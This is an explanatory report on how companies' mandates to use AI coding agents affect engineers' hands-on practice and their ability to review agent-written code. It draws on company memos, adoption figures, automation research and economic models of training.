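# Mandated AI adoption inside firms and engineers' ability to review agent work

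## Coding agents, code review and the skills a reviewer needs

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Coding agents came into commercial use in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 Google, Anthropic and Snap each attributed well over half of their new code to AI. Many employers now require their engineers to use these tools. Engineers are still responsible for what goes into the product, but they spend less time writing code and more time checking AI-written code. This shift could make them worse reviewers, because checking code well may depend on skills that people maintain by writing it.

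Earlier AI tools raised this worry less sharply. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, worked as a kind of autocomplete. As Bhati (2026) describes it in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, the model suggested the next line or function as the developer wrote, and the developer accepted or rejected it. An agent works on a whole project. It reads the existing code, plans a change across several files, runs commands and tests, tries again when something fails, and delivers a finished change.

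### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order within thirty minutes of placing it, and an engineer does the work by hand. The request is vague, so she asks the product manager what should happen if the warehouse has already packed the box. She searches the codebase, which is all of the company's code, for the parts that handle orders and payments, and learns how they fit together. She writes the code, sees it fail, fixes it, and adds tests, which are small programs that check whether the feature works as intended. Then she opens a pull request (PR), a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into the main codebase. Automated checks run the tests. A colleague reads the added and removed lines and asks what happens if the payment has not yet gone through. She fixes that, the colleague approves, and she merges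 the change.

When an engineer gives the same job to an agent, the engineer types the request, perhaps with a few constraints. The agent searches the codebase, drafts a plan, edits nine files, runs the tests, revises the code until the two failing tests pass, and opens a pull request with a tidy description. In Bhati's comparison of the two ways of working, people are still involved at three points, when they state the intent, review the result and approve the release.

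The engineer who wrote the change by hand examined it as she wrote, which led to her question about the packed box. When an agent writes the change, engineers have to do most of their examination at the end, by reading it.

Agents also make it less clear who counts as a reviewer. Code review is the examination of a pull request by someone other than its author before it is merged. When a person writes the change, two people have normally studied it before the merge. When an agent writes it, the engineer who requested it can count as the reviewer, so only one person may have studied it even though the company's rules haven't changed. Or the engineer may pass it along unread, and a colleague becomes the first person to look at it closely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) draws on 76 sources, most of them articles by working engineers. One practitioner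 in that material says reviewers used to assume that authors understood their own code, but can no longer safely do so with AI.

### How much code agents write

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. Google's engineers still have to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Snap, the maker of Snapchat, also reported a share of at least 65% in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The Microsoft figure most often cited alongside these, 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, dates from April 2025 and is too old to compare.

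Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the highest figure for AI-written code and the fullest account of how it counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counted lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes automatically generated files that no human typed.

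The gap between 80% and 90% at a single company is a reason to treat the measure with caution. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that the share depends heavily on whether one counts throwaway scripts and single-use commands, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in engineers' speed. Google and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so they have an interest in large numbers. Still, the share is a better guide to how little code engineers now type than to how productive they are, and the typing is what matters here. The share doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the code.

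No such measurement exists for the industry as a whole. The closest is a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. EconoTimes reports that the survey's 1,149 respondents estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, counts pull requests rather than lines of code. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. These figures imply about 108 million pull requests of all kinds in March and up to 275 million in September. The totals don't directly measure reviewers' workloads, because GitHub also hosts hobby projects and coursework, much of which nobody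 reviews, but reviewers did not start reading twice as fast in those six months. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, adds that developers uploaded code to the platform 17.9 billion times in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

### What review is for

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections with assigned roles, checklists, a meeting and a rule that nothing passed until someone had verified the repairs. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. But the meetings were expensive, and in the 1990s Lawrence Votta found that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone. Teams gradually dropped the meeting and kept the individual reading. Open-source projects reviewed code by email, and after GitHub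 launched in 2008, the pull request became the usual form.

Code review was originally meant to find defects, and that is still its most obvious purpose. It also spreads knowledge. A colleague who reviews a feature learns that it exists and roughly how it works, and can repair it when the author is on holiday. One engineer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues calls knowledge transfer the primary outcome of review. Review also establishes responsibility, because a named person has looked at the change and agreed to let it in. This matters more when the author is software, which cannot be held to account for an outage. Kamalı and colleagues call review the "primary control surface" for the quality and accountability of AI-produced code.

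A review can serve one of the three purposes without serving the others. When a reviewer approves a change after a glance, the approval still records who is responsible, but the reviewer finds no defects and learns nothing.

### What a reviewer does

Reviewing code is slow because most of what the reviewer needs is not on the screen, as with the colleague looking at the cancellation feature.

She begins by working out what the change is supposed to achieve and why the author chose this approach. Kamalı and colleagues identify this as reviewers' main difficulty even in ordinary, human-written pull requests, since authors often leave the reasons out. She then traces the logic by following an order through the new code: the customer clicks, the program checks the time, and the program issues a refund. Next she imagines failures, such as the customer clicking twice or the payment company's server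 not responding. Last, and hardest, she looks for what is missing. If the program should also tell the warehouse to stop packing and nobody wrote that part, the changed lines displayed in the pull request won't show the omission. She will notice it only if she already understands how the whole system should behave.

Tests help with some of this, but an agent that misunderstood the request may write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and then every check passes.

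### Three ways review can weaken

The cancellation feature can go wrong in at least three ways that a reviewer might miss, each for a different reason.

The reviewer may have lost general skill, the knowledge an engineer carries from one job to the next. For example, the agent's code might check that the order has not been refunded and then issue the refund as a separate step. If a customer clicks twice quickly, both clicks can pass the check before either refund goes through, and the shop pays twice. Engineers who have debugged this kind of fault tend to recognise it. A reviewer who has not written or debugged such code for two years may find each step correct on its own and miss the fault.

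A reviewer may also be highly skilled but not understand this particular codebase. Perhaps an old program runs every night and sends the warehouse every paid order that has not shipped, including those the customer has cancelled. The new feature may have no faults of its own, but cancelled orders will still ship. The reviewer could not know about the nightly program from general expertise alone.

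Finally, the reviewer may have the skill and understanding but lack the time or attention to use them. She knows about double clicks and the nightly program, but she has nineteen other pull requests waiting and a meeting in ten minutes. She approves the change because the tests have passed and the description looks sensible.

These three failures look the same in the company's records, which show a pull request, an approval and later a customer complaint, but they need different remedies. Regular coding without AI might restore the first reviewer's ability to spot faults, but it wouldn't help the third, who would have even less time. Smaller changes and a shorter queue would help the third reviewer, but the first would still miss the double refund. The second needs someone to walk her through the order system, or she needs to help maintain it. An excellent engineer hired from outside brings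 general skill but, for the first few months, has almost no understanding of the firm's own code.

Engineers call this shortfall cognitive debt, meaning the gap between how well people understand a software system and how well their work on it requires them to. The term spread after a February 2026 post by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, a co-author of the review by Tavantzis and colleagues. Storey and her co-authors stress that the debt arises when the work needs an understanding that nobody on the team has, not whenever one developer lacks it. Developers have always used code they did not fully understand, and one person's gap does little harm if a colleague can fill it. The debt can build up unnoticed while the product works and the tests pass.

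The three weaknesses also make one another worse. A reviewer who skims for lack of time learns less about the system, and so needs longer to review the next change properly. One source in the same collection describes how this starts: when there is more generated code than reviewers can check carefully, they usually review it in less depth. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect a further loop, in which developers who no longer understand their systems rely more on AI for decisions they cannot judge, but they say nobody has yet investigated it.

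The evidence for pressure on reviewers' time is firmer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different dates. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. One would expect this if agents send reviewers more work, or work that needs more correction. It is not evidence that reviewers had become less skilled, and the extra comments suggest that many were still reading the changes.

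### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The common fear of "deskilling" covers two problems. One is skill atrophy, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. The other is a failure of skill formation, which means a person never acquires the skill. An engineer with fifteen years of experience who stops writing code in 2026 risks atrophy. A graduate hired in 2026 who has only ever directed agents has little skill to lose, but he may never learn to spot a double refund.

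Practitioners often conflate skill atrophy, in which engineers lose skills they had, with failed skill formation, in which they never acquire them. Under the heading of skill atrophy, Tavantzis and colleagues quote an engineer who worries that developers' "ability to learn is seriously diminished" without the friction of working directly with code, which is a worry about formation. To show atrophy, researchers have to test the same experienced people before and after a long spell away from coding, or find a good comparison group. To show failed formation, they can compare beginners who learn with and without AI, which takes hours or weeks instead of years. Results about students therefore do not establish what happens to veterans. Failed formation could also go unnoticed for a decade while a firm's older engineers still catch the faults, leaving the firm with nobody to replace them.

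### From mandate to missed error

A mandate is a top-down requirement to use AI tools or to reach an AI-driven output target. The argument that mandates endanger software has four steps: mandates lead engineers to do less hands-on coding, the engineers lose skill or understanding, their reviews get weaker, and more errors reach the product. Each step needs its own evidence, and any of them could be wrong. A mandate that raises output can also weaken review within weeks, before engineers lose any skill or understanding, because reviewers are short of time and attention.

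The last link is harder to test than it looks. If *N* is the number of changes, *d* the average number of faults in each and *c* the share of faults that reviewers catch, then

errors passed = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a company merges 100 changes a week, one in ten has a fault, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Four faults get through each week. If management requires engineers to double their output and the fault rate stays the same, eight get through, even though the reviewers are as good as before. They would have to catch 80% to bring the number back to four. If the agents then improve so that only one change in 25 has a fault, the 200 changes contain eight faults, and reviewers who now catch only 50% let four through, the same number as at the start. The number of missed faults therefore doesn't show by itself whether reviewers have got worse. Researchers need to measure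 the catch rate directly, for instance by planting known faults and measuring the share that reviewers find.

Many of Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. If agents keep improving, the case for dropping human review may strengthen even as engineers get worse at reviewing.

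It is also unclear whether working with agents weakens engineers' ability to review code. Directing an agent and reading its output all day is itself practice, and may maintain some skills while others fade. Reviewing code may also require different abilities from writing it.

Engineers may stop writing code by hand because the tool is good, whether or not their employer requires them to use it, and in such cases a mandate explains little. One anonymous Anthropic employee had started "leaning hard" into using Claude about a year earlier and had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they produce. A mandate matters most where it pushes engineers further or faster than they would have gone by themselves, or stops them from writing a piece of code by hand when they think they should.

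## What companies have required of their engineers

Mandates range from a chief executive saying that everyone should use AI to a company firing engineers who had not signed up for a coding tool. By February 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and some much smaller firms were tracking their workers' use of AI, and several had tied it to performance reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI*. In October 2025, 42% of tech workers told the consulting firm Section that their direct manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier.

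Memos and executives' statements are good evidence of what management wants and what engineers stand to gain or lose, but weak evidence of how engineers work, because an engineer may ignore a target or may have passed it long before her manager set it. They also can't show whether anyone has lost the ability to code.

### An expectation at Shopify and a deadline at Coinbase

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo in late March 2025 and published it in early April. He called reflexive use of AI a "baseline expectation" and told employees that opting out of learning it was not feasible (Workplace Journal, *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use*, 2025). The memo set no quota, but AI use became part of performance and peer reviews, and before hiring, a team had to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" (quoted in Fortune,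 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO* adds that every project had to use AI in its prototype phase and that the rules also applied to executives.

The hiring rule could affect review even if nobody changes how they code. If agents increase the amount of code to review while the rule keeps the number of engineers steady, each engineer has more to check. A team short of reviewers would have to show that AI can't do the reviewing before it could hire more.

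Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, fired some engineers for not signing up for AI coding tools. Coinbase had bought licences for GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, and Armstrong heard that getting every engineer started might take several quarters. He told them all to sign up by the end of the week and held a Saturday meeting for those who had not. Some had been travelling, but others had no good reason, "and they got fired", he said on a podcast in August 2025. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also reports that he wanted to raise the AI-written share of the company's code from about a third to half by the end of the quarter.

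Engineers had to do very little to meet the deadline. Armstrong told them that they didn't have to use the tools every day until the company had trained them, so an engineer could sign up on Friday and go on writing code by hand. Engineers could learn more about the company's intentions from the firings than from the task. In May 2026, when Coinbase laid off 14% of its employees, Armstrong again pointed to how much faster engineers could ship software with AI, according to Fortune (2026).

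### AI use in reviews and promotions

Meta told employees in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact". In 2026 this became part of formal evaluations, which affect promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Company dashboards show adoption by team. According to Slashdot's summary, Meta's review system can also track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI assistance.

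The official criterion is impact, but managers also look at usage. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) cites an engineering manager at Meta who says that managers can see how many tokens each engineer has used when they meet to compare ratings. A token is about three-quarters of a word of text that a model reads or writes. The count is neither good nor bad by itself, but managers now consider an engineer with low impact and low token use a blatant low performer, and they see very high use by a strong performer as a sign of commitment to AI.

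This arrangement could hurt careful reviewers. An engineer who spends much of a quarter closely reading her colleagues' changes writes less code of her own, and the faults she catches go unnoticed because they never cause incidents. If she also uses few tokens, her record makes it look as if she did little.

Google began to count AI use in some software engineers' reviews in 2026, though Slashdot's summary of the Journal's report gives no criteria. At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, managers can see each engineer's use of AI tools on dashboards and consider it when deciding promotions, so an engineer who uses the tools little may miss a promotion even without breaking any rule.

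Some smaller firms try to judge results instead of how much people use AI. *Google, Meta, Amazon* (Barth, 2026) reports that Conductor, a digital marketing company with 300 employees, scores staff from one to five and gives the top scores to people whose AI workflows improve their colleagues' results. Barth also reports that employment lawyers warn that scoring people on AI use may discriminate against older workers. On a software team, older workers are often the people who have reviewed code the longest.

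### Targets for AI-written code

Targets for the share of code that AI writes put the most direct pressure on hands-on coding. Internal Meta documents that Business Insider obtained in March 2026 set out several such targets. Meta's creation organisation, which builds the company's core creative features, wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code (code saved to the project's tracked history) with AI in the first half of 2026. The Scalable Machine Learning organisation set a goal of 50% to 80% AI-assisted code for February (The Week, 2026).

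These goals were looser than some coverage suggested. *Why Meta is Forcing Engineers to Use AI for Coding* (Sharma, 2026) describes Meta as enforcing them, but also reports the company's position that it rewards impact, not usage percentages. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes a senior engineering manager on the machine-learning goal: "We are not tracking this via metrics." Another goal was only that 80% of mid-level and senior engineers adopt the tools. The documents set goals for whole divisions, and the coverage mentions no penalty for individuals who miss them.

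Still, a share target has an awkward property. If an engineer commits *h* lines that she wrote by hand and *a* lines that AI wrote, the AI share is

*a* / (*a* + *h*),

which exceeds 75% only when *a* is more than three times *h*. Suppose she would like to write 300 lines by hand in a month when the work needs 1,000 lines in all. She can cut her own writing to fewer than 250 lines. Or she can keep her 300 and commit more than 900 lines of AI code, at least 200 more than the work needed. Cutting back costs her practice, and padding costs a colleague the time to review the extra code. Much also depends on what counts as AI-assisted, since the term can cover anything from an accepted autocomplete suggestion to a change that an agent wrote from start to finish.

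Amazon's goal is much easier to meet. The company wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). A developer could count toward that goal by using AI once and writing the rest of the week's code by hand.

Meta has also asked engineers across the company to produce at least one code change a week with MetaCode, its in-house coding agent. The purpose was to improve the coding ability of Meta's own models. Vice president Maher Saba made the request in a memo, which Mann describes in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

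### A default toolset at Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells business software, made Cursor and its own tool CodeGenie the default coding agents for its development teams and directed the teams to build AI into their daily work. Wei, Shankar and Nimmagadda report in *How Salesforce Engineering Operationalized AI Productivity at Scale* that more than 90% of engineers in six divisions were using the tools within three weeks. A system called Engineering 360 recorded each person's token use and showed which groups were inactive, so that managers could offer them support or training. Wei and colleagues mention no penalty for engineers who declined to use the tools.

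Salesforce has given two conflicting accounts of why adoption was so high. Wei and colleagues write that the tools spread "not because they were mandated" but because they made work more efficient. On another company page, Salesforce attributes full adoption to "both a top-down mandate and grassroots empowerment". Once a company has directed every team to use a tool, the adoption rate can't show how many engineers would have chosen it.

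Salesforce acknowledges that AI tools made code review "harder, not easier", because reviewers were "drowning in volume" while they looked for subtle bugs and security problems. It responded with an AI tool for first-pass review. It is also exploring measures such as ease of maintenance and low churn, meaning that engineers don't soon have to rewrite the code. The adoption metrics that Wei and colleagues list, such as token volume and accepted suggestions, would have looked good even as reviewers fell behind.

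### Why companies did not leave it to choice

Executives' most common reason for a mandate is that people who had the tools weren't using them. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders for its 2026 report on AI in companies and found that fewer than 60% of employees with access to AI used it in their daily work, according to Barth. Meta's internal surveys found that many of its engineers did not use the available tools consistently, according to eWeek.

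Lütke's explanation was that using AI well is an "unobvious skill" and that many people give up when their first prompt doesn't produce what they wanted. On this view, the gains come only with practice, so an employee who drops the tool after one try hasn't learned what it can do, and a requirement gets her past the frustrating early stage.

That is plausible, but low uptake can also mean that the tool doesn't suit the work. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI for some tasks because it would have interrupted their work or taken longer. Usage figures don't show whether an engineer never learned the tool or learned it and judged it unhelpful for the job.

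### When usage becomes the goal

A company that can't easily measure the quality of work may reward something it can count, which gives employees a reason to raise the count whether or not the work improves. At Amazon, an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform, and some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026 after concerns about the computing bill. "Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's word for running up AI use for its own sake. A few months earlier, executives had treated heavy use as a mark of a good engineer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth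 of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

Anecdotes like these don't show how common the gaming is. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure it in *When Less Is More* because they had the text of every query that employees sent to an internal AI assistant at a large medical-device company in China. In the first month, only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated failures.

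The mandate got people to try the tool. By the end of June 2025, three months later, 59.1% had used it at least once; the rest had not, despite the threat of a fine. Most users aimed only to meet the quota. Active users' monthly totals were exactly 200 queries in 12% of cases and no higher than 220 in 95%. Activity surged in the last days of each month. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work.

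The company then halved the target. Some branches applied the change at once, others waited, and 15 kept the old target through the end of the year, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same months. The lower target cut monthly use by about 29 queries per person, of which about 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 salespeople with individual results, perhaps because they spent less time trying to meet the target, though the data don't show why.

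Most of these employees were not engineers, and a chat assistant is not a coding agent, so the percentages may not apply to software teams. The study does show that a demanding quota can lead to a lot of pointless use, even where employees also find the tool helpful. Output targets may harm software more than usage quotas do, because an engineer who pads her output creates code that someone has to review, while a salesperson who repeats a query mainly wastes her own time.

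Managers can also misread a count that nobody has gamed. Uber found that "power users", who work with agents on at least 20 days a month, produced 52% more pull requests than engineers who use AI less. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called this a change in productivity unlike any he had seen. Orosz objects that the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality or their value to the business. The comparison also doesn't show that the agents caused the difference, since prolific engineers may be keener to use them.

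### Retreats and revisions

In April 2025, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would become "AI-first" and would assess employees on their AI use in performance reviews. In April 2026 he said that Duolingo had dropped the assessment. This removed a penalty for working by hand but added no reward for it. Some employees had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for AI's sake, and von Ahn had come to think that it was pushing AI into work where AI sometimes did not fit. He said that what mattered was doing the job as well as possible, and that where AI couldn't help, "I'm not going to force you to do that". Munis also reports that von Ahn thinks AI-written code can be hard to debug.

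Other companies pulled back on AI use mainly to save money. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. In July, *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) described a wider change in incentives as costs rose. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. A spending cap may lead some engineers to write more code by hand, but those near their limit could also save tokens by having the agent run fewer tests or explain less of what it did.

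Lütke, whose memo set the early example, complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", his term for poor AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review and fix. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Lütke thought AI was helping people produce more while taking up their colleagues' time. A metric that counts the author's output but not the reviewer's hours would encourage this.

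Amazon revised its guidance for engineers on October 27, 2026, but kept its metrics. In a memo to staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm as targets. But he wrote that AI adoption and token use "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers and teams who weren't adopting AI or increasing their output were falling behind. He advised managers to ask why the lightest users weren't using AI effectively, and to check whether the heaviest users were delivering correspondingly more. Tilo points out that the memo leaves open whether Amazon uses the metrics in formal reviews or promotions, but an engineer who knows about the dashboards has little reason to assume that the metrics don't matter to their career.

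Counting reviews is the closest any of these policies comes to rewarding review, but by that measure an engineer who approves twenty changes at a glance scores higher than one who studies five and finds a serious fault. In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to a Financial Times report cited by Orosz. The rule gives review to experienced people but adds to their workload, and the reports mention no extra time for it.

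Hands-on practice has even less protection. Terkowitz told engineers that if their work does not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons and tell their manager. This protects an engineer who can show that the tool doesn't help, but not one who writes some code by hand to stay good at judging code when an agent could have finished the work faster.

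## Why supervising skill may fade and why a firm may let it

These companies' current policies give engineers little opportunity for hands-on practice. How much that matters depends on whether people can still supervise a task effectively after they stop doing it themselves. Researchers on industrial automation took up this question four decades before coding agents existed.

### What automation leaves for people

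In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the operator's job in an automated industrial plant. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

Taking over an automated process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet the operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

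The operator also loses her sense of the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find out what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. The closest equivalent in software is an engineer's understanding of a particular codebase, which she builds while changing it.

Bainbridge also saw the difference between losing a skill and never acquiring it. The operators monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that later generations would never acquire the skills those operators were "riding on". Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

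Bainbridge's point about diagnosis has a close counterpart in reading code, though her point about physical control doesn't. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, whereas a code reviewer can leave a pull request open until the next day, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to an engineer repairing agent-written code during an outage, or to a reviewer who is always rushing through a long queue. It doesn't establish how quickly skill fades, which has to be measured, as researchers have done with pilots and doctors.

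### Why rare errors go unnoticed

Watching for faults is hard even for people who have kept their skills. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers could likewise fill in a compulsory review checklist without paying attention to the work they are reviewing.

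Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. The field takes its vocabulary from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote in 1997. In their terms, people misuse automation when they rely on it too much and disuse it when they neglect a tool that would help. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance. Critics could accuse some AI mandates of such abuse.

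John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, and that it should vary with the task. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 90 routine changes with a 1% fault rate and 10 payment changes with a 20% fault rate. It gets about 97 of the 100 right. A reviewer who relies on that overall record will skim the payment changes along with the rest, though they contain two of the roughly three faults.

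Some reduction in checking is reasonable. If a careful review takes half an hour and one change in ten has a fault, a reviewer finds a fault every five hours on average. When the agent improves to one in a hundred, it takes her fifty hours. An employer who wants the same care must make those fifty hours seem worthwhile to her. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) discusses a model by Bastani and Cachon in which paying people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, to the point that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

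Fewer faults also mean less practice at finding them. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers can learn most from an AI that mostly works and occasionally fails. They have no reason to stay ready for failures if it never fails, and little reason to use it if it fails constantly. Bainbridge considered making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the computer.

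### When practice pays for the firm

Suppose a firm's managers accept all this. They may still let their engineers' skill decline, because practice costs money now and any benefit comes later. Using *N* for the number of changes an engineer reviews in a year and *d* for the average number of faults in each, keeping her in practice pays for the firm when

*s* × *v* × *N* × *d* × Δ*c* × *L* > *K*.

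Here Δ*c* is how much continued practice raises the share of faults she catches, *L* is the average cost of a missed fault, and *K* is the value of the output she gives up each year to practise. The benefit appears only after some years, so *s* is the chance that she still works at the firm by then and *v* is today's value of a dollar saved then.

An example with invented numbers shows why a firm may let the skill fade. Suppose an engineer writes code by hand for half a day a week, which costs the firm $15,000 of output a year. She reviews 500 changes a year, of which 20 have faults. Practice lets her catch 60% of the faults instead of 50%, or two more a year. Each missed fault would cost the firm $12,000, so the practice saves $24,000. But the saving comes three years later, when a dollar is worth 80 cents in today's money and there is a 60% chance that she is still at the firm. That makes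 the saving worth $11,520 to the firm today, less than the $15,000 the practice costs.

If she leaves, though, she takes her skill with her. Suppose her next employer gives her similar work. Her practice is then worth $19,200 to her employers combined, more than the $15,000 it costs. The industry would gain from it, but her current employer would still be right to refuse, based on its own costs and benefits.

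Those accounts are also likely to understate the benefit. The $15,000 shows up within weeks as fewer pull requests, while the two extra faults she catches leave little trace. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that managers who replace juniors with AI see savings on every line, while the loss goes unrecorded because "the account in which it would appear does not exist". *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises a model by Bondi and Johnson in which standard productivity measures can overstate AI's long-run benefit because they don't fully count changes in workers' skill.

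Practice is not always worth paying for. If agents improve until only one change in 50 has a fault, the benefit to the whole industry in the example falls to $9,600, and it is sensible to let the skill fade. But if the engineer then has to review twice as many changes, the benefit returns to $19,200.

The difficulty with *s* is an old one in economics. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market won't pay for general training, because a trained worker can take the skill to any employer that will pay for it. Workers pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. When training is useful only inside one firm, the firm and the worker share the cost and the return. If Becker is right, a firm has more reason to pay for an engineer's understanding of its own codebase, which rivals can't use, than for her general ability to spot a double refund.

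Workers' ability to change jobs can also help. Singh and colleagues argue that where salary bands stop firms from outbidding each other, firms can compete by offering jobs that build skill. An engineer who fears becoming unemployable might turn down a firm that never lets her write code. In their model, this competition can lead firms to invest more in skill if workers care enough about it, but the investment shifts towards workers whose skill is already close to the AI's. A firm whose workers couldn't leave would put most of its effort into the least skilled, who have the most to learn.

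A firm can avoid the expense by hiring experts whom someone else has trained. This works for any one firm as long as enough others keep training. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing entry-level tasks and each firm is too small to consider how its own automation affects learning across the industry. When the scope for learning is large enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the better one, skilled managers use the technology to create new tasks, and juniors learn from them. In the worse one, firms automate so much entry-level work that learning slows or stops. Cheaper technology improves the better state and pushes the worse one closer to no learning. Profits are about the same in both, so firms would get little warning from their earnings.

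Reversing a mandate may be difficult. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy more successful peers and lose skill while they rely on AI. In the model, a period of low prices can make a population dependent on AI, and the dependence can persist after prices rise again because people have become worse at working without it. If a company restricts its engineers' use of agents to save money, the engineers could be slower by hand than they were before the mandate.

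### Who trains the next reviewers

Juniors' routine work has traditionally funded their training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients for a first-year associate's contract review while she learns the trade. If AI does the routine work, the firm has to pay for her training without that income. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", below which a worker competes with AI and above which she can direct and check it. One of his examples of work above this threshold is recognising a subtle security flaw in AI-generated code.

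The employment figures fit this account, though they don't prove it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month through June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

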